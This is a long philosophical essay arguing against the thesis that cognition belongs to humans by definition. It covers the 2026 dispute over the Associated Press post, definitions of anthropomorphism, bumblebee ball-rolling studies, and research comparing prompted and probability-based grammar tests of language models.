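# Can Cognition Be Defined as Something Only Humans Have? The Case Against Attributing Thought to Machines

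## The claim that only humans can think

The human-only thesis holds that only human beings can have cognition, because of what the word means and not because of anything machines happen to lack. On this view, thinking is something human beings do, much as only a woman can be a widow, and anyone who says that a machine thinks has misunderstood the word. Most other answers to the question of whether machines can think depend on what machines do or how they work, which the human-only thesis considers unnecessary to examine.

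Cognition includes perceiving, remembering, reasoning, understanding and problem-solving. People disagree about which other capacities count, and much of the dispute over whether machines have cognition depends on the answer. That dispute is now mostly about large language models (LLMs), neural networks that engineers train to predict text and then usually train further to converse, reason and use tools.

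Cognition differs from felt experience and from moral status, which a being has if its interests count for their own sake. Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, relies on the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is felt experience, and access consciousness, in which information is available to many parts of a mind at once. Masley holds that current models think and understand, but does not argue that they feel anything. Moral status also differs from cognition, since nobody thinks it is acceptable to hurt a newborn baby because it can reason about very little.

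In September 2026 the Associated Press, a news agency whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, wrote on X, "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand." *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (Landymore, 2026) reports the post and the replies to it. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, answered that AI systems clearly do think. Ball argued that a definition of "think" is wrong if it excludes something able to solve a Millennium Problem, one of a set of mathematical problems with a million-dollar prize for each. Ball was referring to a solution credited to OpenAI's models, a claim that Landymore describes as "fraught with controversy". Defenders of the human-only thesis hold that no such achievement can show that a machine thinks.

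### The argument

Set out in steps, their reasoning runs:

1. "Cognition" names a human capacity.
2. A machine is not human.
3. So to say that a machine thinks applies the word to the wrong kind of thing.
4. So no performance by a machine could be evidence that it thinks.

The conclusion follows only if "cognition" in the opening premise names a capacity that *only* humans can have, which is a stronger claim than the wording suggests. Walking, for example, is a human capacity that ducks also have. With the stronger premise, the argument applies to much more than computers, since "a chimpanzee is not human" works equally well as step 2. A defender can deny that chimpanzees think or can widen the premise to include animals, but the second option needs a reason to include animals and still exclude machines.

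Step 3 is the claim that attributing thought to a machine is a category mistake, as in "the number two is blue", where the predicate cannot sensibly apply to the thing. Philosophers have several theories of what goes wrong in such sentences, but the argument depends only on machine thought being ruled out in advance, whatever the machine does.

Some words do behave as step 4 describes. A machine that sorts ballots does not vote, however accurately it sorts them. A forged banknote that no bank could tell from a real one is still a forgery, because whether a banknote is genuine depends on where it came from. Anyone who cited the quality of the printing as evidence that the note was genuine would misunderstand the word. If "thinks" is a word like "votes", then Ball's appeal to solved problems makes the same mistake. If it is more like "climbs", which applies to anything that gets up the tree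 in roughly the right way, then performance is the right evidence. The four steps do not establish which kind of word "thinks" is, and premise 1 assumes an answer.

A weaker claim is easy to accept in place of step 4. In Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, the linguist Emily M. Bender and her co-author Nanna Inie write that even flawless execution of a task that people associate with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. This is plausible, but one can accept it and still treat performance as a sign of thinking. A high thermometer reading, for example, is good evidence of a fever even though it does not make the patient feverish.

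### Two claims that resemble it

The human-only thesis often appears in the company of two other claims, and writers slide from one to another within a paragraph. The following sentences sound alike:

- A machine cannot think, because thinking is what human beings do.
- A machine cannot think, because only living things have minds.
- Today's language models cannot think, because they cannot solve a problem unlike any in their training data.

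The claim that only humans can think is a conceptual claim, which its defenders hold to be true because of what its words mean. No observation of a machine could count against it. A critic has to argue about meaning instead, for example by showing that careful speakers use "thinks" literally when they apply it to crows, or that the definition would commit its defenders to saying that aliens who built a spaceship did so without thinking.

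The sentence about living things states the life-necessity thesis. This thesis allows that crows and octopuses can think, so anyone who holds it for that reason has given up the human-only thesis. A mind in something that was not alive would refute it. The two sides would probably disagree about any proposed example, so it would be more useful to find evidence about which feature of organisms minds depend on and whether an engineer could build that feature into something lifeless.

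The sentence about training data is an empirical claim, which researchers can test by writing new problems, keeping them out of the training data and checking how the machines do on them. Such claims can be true and important, but they can also go out of date because they describe particular machines at a particular time. Bender (2026) makes one when she writes that separate systems do chess-playing, translation, protein folding and question-answering, and that marketing them all as "AI" creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly. A single model that did several of these jobs would be evidence against this claim, and current language models both translate and answer questions.

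Many sceptical statements about AI are empirical claims when read in full. According to the summary of Norman Lewis's spiked article *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (2026), even the most advanced models cannot think or reason "as humans do". In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses why AI does not think or reason like humans, and how researchers could better measure "machine cognition". An octopus can see without seeing as humans do, and saying that machines think differently from people, or less well, similarly allows that they might think. If cognition were human by definition, "machine cognition" would be a contradiction in terms and researchers would have nothing to measure.

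### What kind of definition is premise 1?

A definition can do at least three things. It can report how people use a word, as a dictionary does. It can stipulate a use, as when a fisheries law defines "fish" to include crabs. Or it can try to say what the thing itself is, as zoologists did when they concluded that whales are mammals, though many people at the time called them fish. A stipulation may be convenient or perverse, but it isn't accurate or inaccurate in the way a report is. A statement of what a thing is can be wrong even if every speaker agrees with it.

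"'Cognition' names a human capacity" can do any of these jobs, and the argument comes out differently each time.

As a description of usage, the premise is doubtful, because biologists write about animal cognition and Ball is a competent speaker of English. Even if it were accurate, it would not settle whether machines think. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) pointed out that if common use fixes the meaning of "think", we would have to find out whether machines think by holding something like a Gallup poll. He called that absurd and replaced the question with a test of conversation. We can keep the question and still agree that a poll would only show how people use the word.

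If the premise is a stipulation about how to use the word "cognition", nobody can refute it, but we also learn nothing about machines from it. A machine that plans, infers and corrects its own errors would lack cognition by definition, and anyone who wanted to describe what it does have would coin another word. People would then ask the same questions about machine thought using the new word.

Some writers openly stipulate their definitions. Guest (2026), in *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?*, proposes that AI is "usefully seen" as a relationship between technology and people in which artefacts appear to perform human cognitive labour. This definition covers the abacus and the neural network, as well as the alarm clock, which replaced the knocker-upper, a person who woke workers by tapping on their windows. Guest offers it as a tool for asking whether a technology harms or helps the people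 whose work it affects, and it may well be good for that. But the words "appear" and "human" already attribute the cognition to people, so a reader who then concluded that artefacts lack cognition would only be repeating what the definition assumes.

The remaining possibility is that premise 1 is a claim about what cognition is. On this reading the premise matters a great deal, but it is open to challenge. Someone has to show that being human is part of the nature of reasoning or understanding, and not just true of the reasoners we happened to meet first. Scientific definitions of cognition bear on that, and so might the behaviour of machines, which step 4 was meant to exclude as evidence. So the argument seems to need two readings of premise 1 at once, because it gets its certainty from the stipulation and its importance from the claim about what cognition is.

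The Associated Press post mixes advice about wording with a claim about minds. A stylebook's advice on wording amounts to stipulation for a newsroom, and there can be good reasons for it whatever the truth about minds. *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (Bender and Inie, 2026) recommends describing systems by what people build and use them to do, partly because this keeps responsibility with the people. The Associated Press went further and asserted that the systems do not think. Landymore reports that Alan Rozenshtein, of the AI company Anthropic, doubted that a stylebook should be making "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, made a different objection. He pointed out that writers use mental vocabulary all the time without meaning it literally, and that an Associated Press film review had described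 the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving.

Defenders of machine thought can't rest their case on a definition any more than their opponents can. Ball's reply assumes that whatever can solve a Millennium Problem must be thinking, which is what someone who treats "thinks" like "votes" denies. Masley sets out to show that current models have the qualities necessary and sufficient for real thinking, but that argument is only as good as the choice of qualities.

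### How people state the position

*Artificial Intelligence? I think not!*, a July 2024 essay on Oxford University Press's blog, states the human-only thesis in a fairly pure form. It calls attributing thought or understanding to computer programs "simply a category mistake". It argues that more computing power makes no difference, because no amount of it can "jump the ontological barrier" between code and intelligence. These claims are step 3 followed by step 4.

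The author's reasons for this claim are more mixed. One is historical. The word "intelligence" comes from the Latin *intellectus*, which before modern times meant the mind's participation in a spiritual order running through reality, and the author argues that applying it to calculation narrows its meaning. This old usage supports the human-only thesis less than it might seem to, since medieval philosophers also ascribed *intellectus* to God and the angels. Another reason, taken from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, is that understanding depends on having a body and finding one's way about in a world, and algorithms do neither. A robot with a body and a history of getting around would weaken this argument. If the author would still deny that such a robot thinks, the objection doesn't rest on the lack of a body. The author also hints at the life-necessity thesis by remarking that human beings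 are living organisms whose distinguishing gift is reason.

The essay's strongest argument is that we can conceive of computers reaching human understanding only if we first redefine understanding in functionalist terms, that is, by what a state does within a system and not by what the system is made of. The essay argues that Turing and later AI researchers reduced intelligence to problem-solving and then announced that machines could have it. This criticism is fair where a functionalist has offered no independent reason for the definition, but it doesn't support the essay's own definition, which also needs an independent reason.

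Hannah Yee-Fen Lim, who teaches business law at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, grants that AI systems surpass people at some tasks. But in *The dangerous illusion that AI understands, thinks and cares*, Lim (2026) writes that they also "fail spectacularly because they are only machines" and have a semblance of intelligence, "but not true intelligence". The objection about failures is empirical and would not apply to a system that stopped failing. The words "only machines" and "true" point towards the human-only thesis, because if being a machine rules out true intelligence, no number of successes could show that a machine has it.

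Lim describes how text generators work: given "thank", the system calculates that "you" is the most probable next word. This suggests another empirical claim, that calculating probable words is the wrong sort of process to be thinking, but the example isn't enough to support it. Predicting the word after "thank" is simple, while predicting the next line of an unfamiliar proof may require something much closer to reasoning, and "predicts the next word" describes both. Lim's practical worry is that people in a vulnerable state will come to harm by treating a program as a person. That worry would still apply if programs could think but did not care about their users.

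Leif Weatherby, a literary scholar at New York University, objects to how people usually talk about thinking machines but also rejects the human-only thesis. According to Princeton's *How to Reason with Words* (2026), he argues in his book *Language Machines* that LLMs generate culture and do not simulate cognition. In an interview with Robin Manley, Weatherby says that these systems produce real language, but in a very different way from humans. For example, they use enormous quantities of data, while people seem to need little. This is an empirical claim about present machines. He also criticizes what he calls "remainder humanism", the habit of answering each new machine achievement by saying that humans do the same thing better or more truly. Lim's "true intelligence" is a good example. Weatherby complains that critics and enthusiasts alike assume a bright line between human and machine,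 which is roughly the assumption that premise 1 requires.

Weatherby's conceptual complaint is about the noun "intelligence". He tells Manley that he is not sure the idea is coherent. *Reify This* (Weatherby, Shoemaker and Recht, 2026) develops a related worry about reification, the treatment of an abstraction as a tangible thing. Its example is the early psychologists Charles Spearman and Cyril Burt, who used a statistical technique to look for a single quantity behind many different test scores and took it for intelligence itself. According to the paper, the technique will extract a common component from any set of measurements, even of oak trees and boat speeds. If this criticism is right, "this model is intelligent" is a muddled sentence, and so is much of what psychologists have said about human intelligence.

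## What anthropomorphism is, and when it is a mistake

Weatherby's doubts about the word "intelligence" apply to people as much as to machines. A more common complaint, made only about machines, is that "the model reasons" is anthropomorphic because it attributes a human characteristic to something that isn't human. Whether calling the sentence anthropomorphic is a criticism depends on what the speaker means by the word, which researchers define in several ways.

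### Definitions with and without a fault built in

*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) defines anthropomorphism as "the attribution of human traits to technology", which leaves open whether the technology has those traits. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) is more explicit. Under its definition, an observer who treats a system as if it understood is anthropomorphizing "whether or not" the system's architecture or behaviour warrants it, so someone who anthropomorphizes a machine could be correct that it understands.

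Other definitions include the idea of error. Scotto (2024), in *The Anthropocentric Bias in Animal Cognition*, defines anthropomorphism as an "(unjustified)" tendency to attribute human properties to other entities, and reports that comparative psychologists have worked hard to avoid this error. Freire and colleagues use a narrower term, the ELIZA effect, for users' mistake of reading more understanding into a program than its mechanisms justify. The effect is named after an early chatbot by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum.

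In *Humanizing Machines*, Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025) define anthropomorphism as something designers and users do together. Designers put human-like cues into a system, such as the pronoun "I", and users respond by projecting a mind onto it. By this definition, a company that gives its chatbot a sympathetic tone is taking part in anthropomorphism, whatever its customers believe about it.

These differences matter when a critic calls "the model reasons" anthropomorphic and concludes that the model doesn't reason. If anthropomorphism is just the attribution of human traits, the conclusion doesn't follow. If it is the *false* attribution of human traits, the conclusion follows, but the critic can't know the sentence is anthropomorphic without already knowing that the model doesn't reason. In the same way, calling a killing "murder" can't prove it was unlawful, because we have to establish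 that it was unlawful before we can call it murder.

A critic who says only that the attribution is *unjustified* has less to prove than one who says it is false. A user who decides that a chatbot understands because it wrote "I see what you mean" has poor evidence, and a critic can say so without knowing whether the chatbot understands. But showing that the evidence is poor doesn't show that the machine can't reason. The critic also has to examine the evidence, a step that defenders of the human-only thesis consider unnecessary.

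Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue circularly in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*. They write that generative models "reproduce linguistic patterns rather than understand meaning", and conclude that treating the patterns as evidence of understanding is a misattribution. This follows from their premise, but Masley denies that premise, so calling Masley's view a misattribution adds nothing to the case against it. Their paper is mainly about trust, and much of what it says about trust holds without the premise.

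Like "a human capacity" in the argument for the human-only thesis, "human traits" in the neutral definition can mean either traits typical of humans or traits that only humans have. Reasoning is certainly typical of humans, but a critic who means that only humans reason has assumed the thesis.

### The same argument about animals

People who study animals have argued for more than a century about when anthropomorphism is a mistake. In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now known as Morgan's canon, against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty when a lower one would explain it. Morgan's fox terrier could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan had watched the dog discover the trick by accident and improve slowly, but a visitor who hadn't seen this might have thought that it understood latches. The canon is sensible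 advice about such cases, but it doesn't imply that animals lack higher faculties. Morgan later added that it allows a higher explanation where there is independent evidence for one.

Scotto complains that researchers apply the canon only to animals. When a person lifts a latch, we assume the person understands latches, though people do many things by habit. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined "anthropodenial" for refusing in advance to consider that another creature shares a human-like trait. The philosopher Cameron Buckner added "anthropofabulation" for judging other creatures by an inflated picture of human performance. Scotto treats the two as complementary, and a researcher who does both will find a wide gap between people and animals whatever the animals do.

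A test's design can also favour humans. Ye (2025), in *Anthropocentrism*, discusses the mirror test of self-recognition, which children typically pass at about age two and many intelligent animals fail. The researcher Alexandra Horowitz made a version for dogs that used smell instead of sight, and the dogs could tell their own altered scent from other scents. Ye sees nothing wrong with starting from a human test, since we have to start somewhere, but it is a mistake to treat self-recognition by sight as the only kind.

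The comparison with animals helps defenders of machine thought less than they might hope, because de Waal's argument relies on evolution. Chimpanzees and people share recent ancestors, so when they behave alike it is reasonable to suspect similar processes. LLMs have no such ancestry. Engineers also train them on human writing, so we would expect their sentences to resemble ours under many hypotheses about how they work inside. The idea of anthropodenial is a good reason not to reject machine reasoning in advance, but it gives us no reason to expect it.

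### Bees that roll balls

Bumblebees are a harder case than chimpanzees because they are only very distantly related to us and have tiny brains. In *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior*, Loukola, Perry and colleagues (2017) gave them a task outside their ordinary foraging. A bee had to move a small ball to a particular place to earn a sip of sugar solution.

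The researchers first taught the bees where the ball had to be. Then they moved it away from there and compared bees that had watched a live or model bee move the ball to the target, bees that had watched a "ghost" demonstration in which a magnet moved the ball without a bee, and bees that had seen no demonstration.

The bees that had watched a live or model bee learned the task most efficiently. The important comparison is with the ghost demonstration, in which a magnet moved the ball to the right place. If bees only needed to see where the ball went, this should have worked as well as watching another bee. According to Science News' *Score! Bumblebees see how to sink ball in goal*, the ghost demonstration helped less, and only a few bees found the solution on their own.

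The bees also improved on what they had seen. The demonstrators had moved balls over long distances, but most of the successful observers used the ball closest to the target, which took less work for the same reward. They did this even when that ball was a different colour from the one in the demonstration. Loukola and colleagues called this "unprecedented cognitive flexibility".

Some of what the bees did is weaker evidence of flexibility. In Live Science's *Goal! Ball-Rolling Bees Score Big Science Wins*, Loukola says that the bees were making their own decisions about how to earn the reward. The article mentions that some of them walked backward with the ball although the demonstrator had walked forward. Dave Goulson, who studies bumblebees at the University of Sussex, told Science News that the study was fascinating, but noted that bees already move backward when they drag nesting material.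 So a bee that walked backward may have been inventing a technique or using an old one. A later paper, *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, points out that some untrained bees rolled balls without any demonstrator, so watching another bee may only speed up a discovery that a bee could make by itself.

Someone who followed Morgan's canon could explain the bee's behaviour as follows. The bee remembers where the ball has to end up, and it takes an interest in balls because it has seen another bee busy with one. It starts at the target, seizes the nearest ball and drags it with movements it already uses on nesting material. This would account for much of the result, including the choice of the closest ball. The explanation relies on simpler processes than insight, but they still include memory, learning from others and applying a lesson about one ball to a ball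 of another colour, all of which are on most lists of cognitive capacities. A successful appeal to Morgan's canon often changes *which* cognitive process we attribute to an animal and leaves it with many others.

Loukola has since tried to rule out old habits by experiment. Scientific American's *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems* describes a chamber in which bees could reach a flower only by getting a ball into the right pit and climbing onto it. The researchers hadn't taught the bees to use the ball this way, and they designed the test to be unlike anything bees meet in nature. Further experiments of this kind can narrow the disagreement, whereas pointing out that bees aren't human would have helped neither side.

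### Two ways to underrate a language model

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2026) accept that anthropomorphism can distort tests of LLMs, but argue that anthropocentrism can too. They name two neglected forms of it. *Auxiliary oversight* is taking a failure as proof that a model lacks an ability when some other demand of the test caused the failure. *Mechanistic chauvinism* is dismissing a model's way of doing a task because humans do it differently.

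A person who fails a mathematics exam in a language they can't read may still be good at mathematics. Bumblebees provide a less obvious example of such a side demand. In *Prior associations affect bumblebees' generalization performance in a tool-selection task*, Chow, Lehtonen and colleagues (2022) trained bees to roll a ball to a goal of the same colour, then tested them with a new colour. Bees trained on blue and yellow were highly successful. Bees trained on blue and orange/red did no better than chance, and bees trained on yellow and orange/red failed. A laboratory that had used only yellow and orange/red might have reported that bumblebees can't learn the concept of matching.

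A model's admirers can use this reasoning to blame any failure on a side demand of the task. To test that explanation, researchers have to remove the suspected demand, leave the rest of the task unchanged, and see whether the model does better. They also have to consider whether a success came from accidental help in the test.

A computer that multiplies in binary is still multiplying, even though almost nobody does it that way on paper. Denying this would be a clear case of mechanistic chauvinism. But there can be good reasons to care how a creature or machine does a task, as another bee experiment shows. In *Bumblebees Learn a Relational Rule but Switch to a Win-Stay/Lose-Switch Heuristic*, MaBouDi, Solvi and Chittka (2020) rewarded one group of bees for choosing larger shapes and another for choosing smaller ones. The bees learned the rule, but after long training they switched to a simpler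 strategy of repeating a choice that had just been rewarded and changing after one that hadn't. Their performance improved throughout, so an observer who looked only at the scores would have missed the switch.

We can fairly say that a bee using the shortcut is no longer applying the rule "choose the larger", because the shortcut relies on an earlier result and so can't guide a first choice, while the rule can. This reason doesn't depend on how humans would do the task. Such criticism is compatible with Millière and Rathkopf's point. A critic can object to a model's method because it fails in cases that matter, but not merely because it differs from ours.

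### Asking about grammar and measuring it

Auxiliary oversight has been easiest to study in tests of grammar. In 2023 Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked three language models whether sentences were grammatically correct. The models' accuracy was close to chance, and they tended to answer yes whatever the sentence. This could suggest that they had not learned to tell good grammar from bad.

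Researchers can also test a language model's grasp of grammar without asking it questions. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and from these a researcher can calculate the probability of a whole sentence. The researcher then compares the probabilities of a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one small respect, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". If the model consistently assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in such pairs, it has learned something about grammar, even if it answers questions about grammar poorly.

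Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared asking models about language with measuring the probabilities they assign to text, and found that the models did worse when asked. They concluded that a wrong answer is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the linguistic knowledge. Answering whether a sentence is grammatical requires understanding the word "grammatical" and following an instruction, as well as some grasp of grammar.

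Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, took the idea from research on children. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can name it themselves, so a test that required speech would miss what they know. Hu and Frank suspected that such extra demands would hurt weaker models most, as they do younger children. They tested 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. For the grammar test they used 650 minimal pairs from a standard collection, and also pairs based on the sentences of Dentella and colleagues. When they asked a model to choose the better sentence, they asked twice, swapping the order of the sentences the second time.

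The models generally did better when scored by the probabilities they assigned than when asked directly, and the gap shrank as the models got larger. Two families of models barely beat chance when asked, at any size. The evidence that the gap shrank was fairly weak for grammar (p = 0.046) but much stronger for a word-prediction task. Hu and Frank found no significant effect of this kind in a fourth type of task, trick questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer.

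*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) reports that when researchers put the sentences of Dentella and colleagues into minimal pairs, models score at or near the maximum on most of the grammatical constructions. The exception is centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another, as in "the mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped". People also perform near chance on those sentences, so counting the failure against the models alone would be anthropofabulation.

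Leivada and colleagues object that minimal pairs give the models an unfair advantage, because people can judge a sentence without seeing a worse one next to it. They argue that if probabilities reflected grammar, some cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and there is no good one.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, reply that nobody should expect a cut-off. They treat the probability of a sentence *s* as depending on the message *m* that a speaker wants to convey and on *g*, which is 1 if the speaker follows the rules of grammar and 0 if not:

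P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), summed over all messages and both values of g

The last term is the important one here. A sentence can be improbable because few people would want to say it. GPT-2, an early language model, gives a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon. A single probability cut-off would therefore fail to separate unusual messages from bad grammar. Comparing two sentences with nearly the same message is informative because it avoids this problem. Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from the formula, including the lack of a clean cut-off, and confirmed them on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese.

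The missing cut-off therefore need not show a lack of grammatical knowledge, though probability alone still can't settle whether a single sentence is grammatical, as a person can. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, tested whether that judgement could be recovered from the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. They took 50,000 ordinary sentences, made damaged copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal state whether a sentence was ordinary or damaged. The classifier did better than probability on collections of sentences that human judges had rated, including sentences that were not in pairs. It did worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from silly ones, so it seems to have picked up grammar rather than mere likelihood. Although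 it was trained only on English, it also worked to some extent in other languages, including Swedish, Russian and Chinese.

A classifier of this kind shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it when writing or answering questions. There is also evidence that writing and answering are partly separate. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 models both by asking them questions about grammar and by measuring the probabilities they assigned to text. Accuracy was high with both methods, but agreement between them was low. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. So a model may not have a single knowledge of grammar that can be measured well through probabilities and badly through questions.

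The results changed again with newer models. Song and colleagues found that models with fewer than 70 billion parameters scored higher when judged by the probabilities they assigned than when asked directly, while larger models scored higher when asked. Chen and Jumelet (2026) later tested six families of models on 121,305 minimal pairs in 101 languages in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*. The table gives the average accuracy of two of these models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, where guessing would score 50%.

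| Model | Correct when asked | Correct by probability |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), before further training | 54.5% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3, after further training | 57.3% | 79.2% |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters), before further training | 84.4% | 85.6% |
| Gemma 4, after further training | 82.3% | 76.1% |

Llama 3 follows the old pattern of scoring well by probability but looking almost ignorant when asked. Gemma 4 reverses it, so a researcher who measured only probabilities would now underrate the finished model. The reversal happened because Gemma 4's probability score fell by more than nine points after further training. Its answers also got slightly worse. Chen and Jumelet can't say why the score fell, since the developers don't publish their training methods. The two researchers' test also covers only grammatical agreement, as in "the system acts" and "the system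 act", and they switched off the extended reasoning that some of the models can do before answering.

Other researchers have found better performance when they ask models for judgements. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) reports that recent models made human-like judgements of acceptability in several languages, though models with public weights did much worse than closed ones. The 2023 results were a poor guide to what language models can do, partly because of the method and partly because the models were soon out of date.

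People who defend the human-only thesis can accept all of this, since on their view even perfect scores wouldn't show that a model *knows* any grammar. But then they should stop citing language models' failures as support for the thesis.

### When human-like systems mislead people

The best case against anthropomorphic language starts from the fact that people see minds very readily, and it doesn't depend on a definition of cognition. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which participants watched triangles and a circle move about and saw a story of pursuit, conflict and escape. An LLM gives a much stronger impression of a mind, because until recently almost everything that could hold a conversation was a person. Freire and colleagues suggest calling this "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

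This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that a chatbot understands us, but only a weak reason to believe that it doesn't. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is poor evidence of a fire, but there may still be one, and we have to look. Freire and colleagues themselves say that not every psychological attribution to an artificial system has to be mistaken.

The practical worry is that people will trust such systems too much. Freire and colleagues group 21 concerns about anthropomorphism into five kinds, which range from mistaken beliefs and emotional effects to harm to institutions. Xiao and colleagues cite cases of users who gave personal financial information to chatbots they took for trustworthy human beings. These users would have been mistaken even if the chatbots could think, because a system that reasons well might still pass that information to its owner.

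Lack and colleagues are particularly concerned about *chain of thought*, the intermediate text that many models now generate before an answer. It may read like a person working through a problem ("First, I identify the relevant variables"), and users often see only a summary of it or a label such as "analysing". Lack and colleagues cite studies finding that this text doesn't always match the process that produced the answer. They also cite evidence from healthcare that the mere presence of an explanation can make people trust an AI system, even when its content is random. A doctor who accepts a recommendation because the reasoning beside it looks sensible may be relying on text that had little to do with how the recommendation was produced. Lack and colleagues would therefore discourage people from asking models to explain their outputs.

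Unfaithful explanations are not evidence that models don't reason. People also give unreliable accounts of why they did things, as Song and colleagues note, and we don't conclude that people can't reason. Requiring a machine's explanations to be perfectly faithful before we credit it with reasoning would be another case of anthropofabulation, though the same requirement is sensible before we let those explanations influence medical treatment.

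Lack and colleagues argue that anthropomorphism makes deference to machines possible but doesn't drive it. People defer to those they consider more competent than themselves. Everyone agrees that humans can think, but we would ask few of them to calculate a dose of medicine. Lack and colleagues also observe that people regularly defer to calculators, which hardly anyone believes have minds. Some of their other evidence has little to do with human-likeness. They report that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to check the source, but these summaries don't look much like a person, and readers may simply be in a hurry.

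All this supports careful wording. "The model explained its reasoning" suggests that the explanation is a true record of that reasoning. A hospital could avoid suggesting this by writing "the model generated an explanation", without taking any view on whether machines can think. The evidence doesn't count against every human-like feature, however. Xiao and colleagues also cite benefits in teaching and online medical consultations, and recommend that designers match such features to what a system can do.

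Anthropomorphic habits can mislead researchers as well as users. Ibrahim and Cheng analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that anthropomorphic terms are common in work on LLMs and becoming more common. They think these terms are often useful, but that the assumptions behind them can narrow research. One assumption is that models should take tests designed for humans, which also contributes to the errors Millière and Rathkopf describe. Another is that models must use natural language to reason. Ibrahim and Cheng want researchers to explore alternatives, and a model that reasoned without words would reason in a rather unhuman way.

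## Is "the machine thinks" a category mistake?

A critic can accept that anthropomorphism is sometimes accurate and still hold that a machine is the wrong kind of thing to think, just as a number is the wrong kind of thing to have a colour. This is step 3 of the argument for the human-only thesis. If this step is right, we can ignore the evidence about language models, because no evidence could show that a machine thinks.

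### Ryle's visitor

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the term "category mistake". *The Concept of Mind* (Ryle, 1949) describes a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields and offices, and then asks where the university is. The visitor expects another building, but the university is just the way these places are organized. A child who watches the battalions of a division march past, and then asks when the division is coming, makes the same mistake.

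Ryle used the idea to attack a theory of *human* minds, which he called "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine" and traced mainly to Descartes. On this theory, a person has a body and a mind, a second, invisible thing whose workings cause the body's intelligent behaviour. Ryle thought that anyone who looks for this second thing is like the visitor looking for the university. When we call someone's argument careful, we are describing how the person argues, not guessing at a separate event behind the argument. Ryle accepted that mental processes such as long division occur, but he thought that listing them alongside physical processes as more items of the same sort was a mistake, like saying that a woman came home "in a flood of tears and a sedan-chair".

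Ryle assumed that people and machines behave differently, but he thought that we recognize intelligence by what people do, for example by whether their arithmetic is good. A critic who grants that a program does everything a good reasoner does, and then complains that the thinking itself is missing, is rather like the visitor. The critic can answer that programs don't do everything a good reasoner does. That may be true, but someone would have to study the programs to find out.

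In *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, Khadangi (2026) applies Ryle's example to machines differently, challenging the subject of the sentence, "the AI", rather than the verb. A chatbot may combine a model, a database, search tools and several separate computations, but the interface gives them all one name and the pronoun "I". Khadangi is mainly concerned with consciousness, and wants anyone who says "the AI" is afraid to specify which physical process has the fear.

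The same question seems easier to answer about reasoning. A mathematician can say that one program, running on one computer on Tuesday afternoon, was reasoning about a proof. It doesn't matter that the program has many parts, since universities and army divisions do too, and we still say that universities award degrees and divisions win battles. Khadangi's point is a good reason to be careful with the phrase "the AI", but it doesn't show that "reasons" is the wrong verb.

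### What is wrong with "the number two is blue"?

Manuel García-Carpintero, who reviewed Ofra Magidor's book *Category Mistakes* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, considers Ryle's Oxford example a borderline category mistake. "The number two is blue" is a clearer example, and philosophers and linguists have several explanations of what is wrong with it. If one of those explanations also applied to "the program is reasoning about the proof", the critic would have grounds for calling that a category mistake too.

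In 1965 Noam Chomsky proposed that category mistakes are ungrammatical. On his theory, "admire" needs an animate subject, so "sincerity admires the boy" breaks a rule of grammar. Magidor's *Category Mistakes*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raises several objections. Hebrew has a verb for picking grapes and another for putting on socks, and using the first for dates or the second for gloves is a category mistake. So Chomsky's grammar would have to mark nouns for whether they refer to grapes or socks, which no other rule of grammar seems to need. Also, "John dreamt that the number two is green" is an acceptable sentence, whereas "John dreamt that rides boy the on" is not.

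Magidor's other main objection is that the oddness depends on context. "The thing I am thinking about is green" is fine if the speaker is thinking about a pen and odd if it is a number, but the grammar is the same. To adapt this to machines, suppose someone receives half a proof from the next room and says, "Whatever is in there is reasoning about the proof." This sentence is grammatical whether the room contains a mathematician or a computer.

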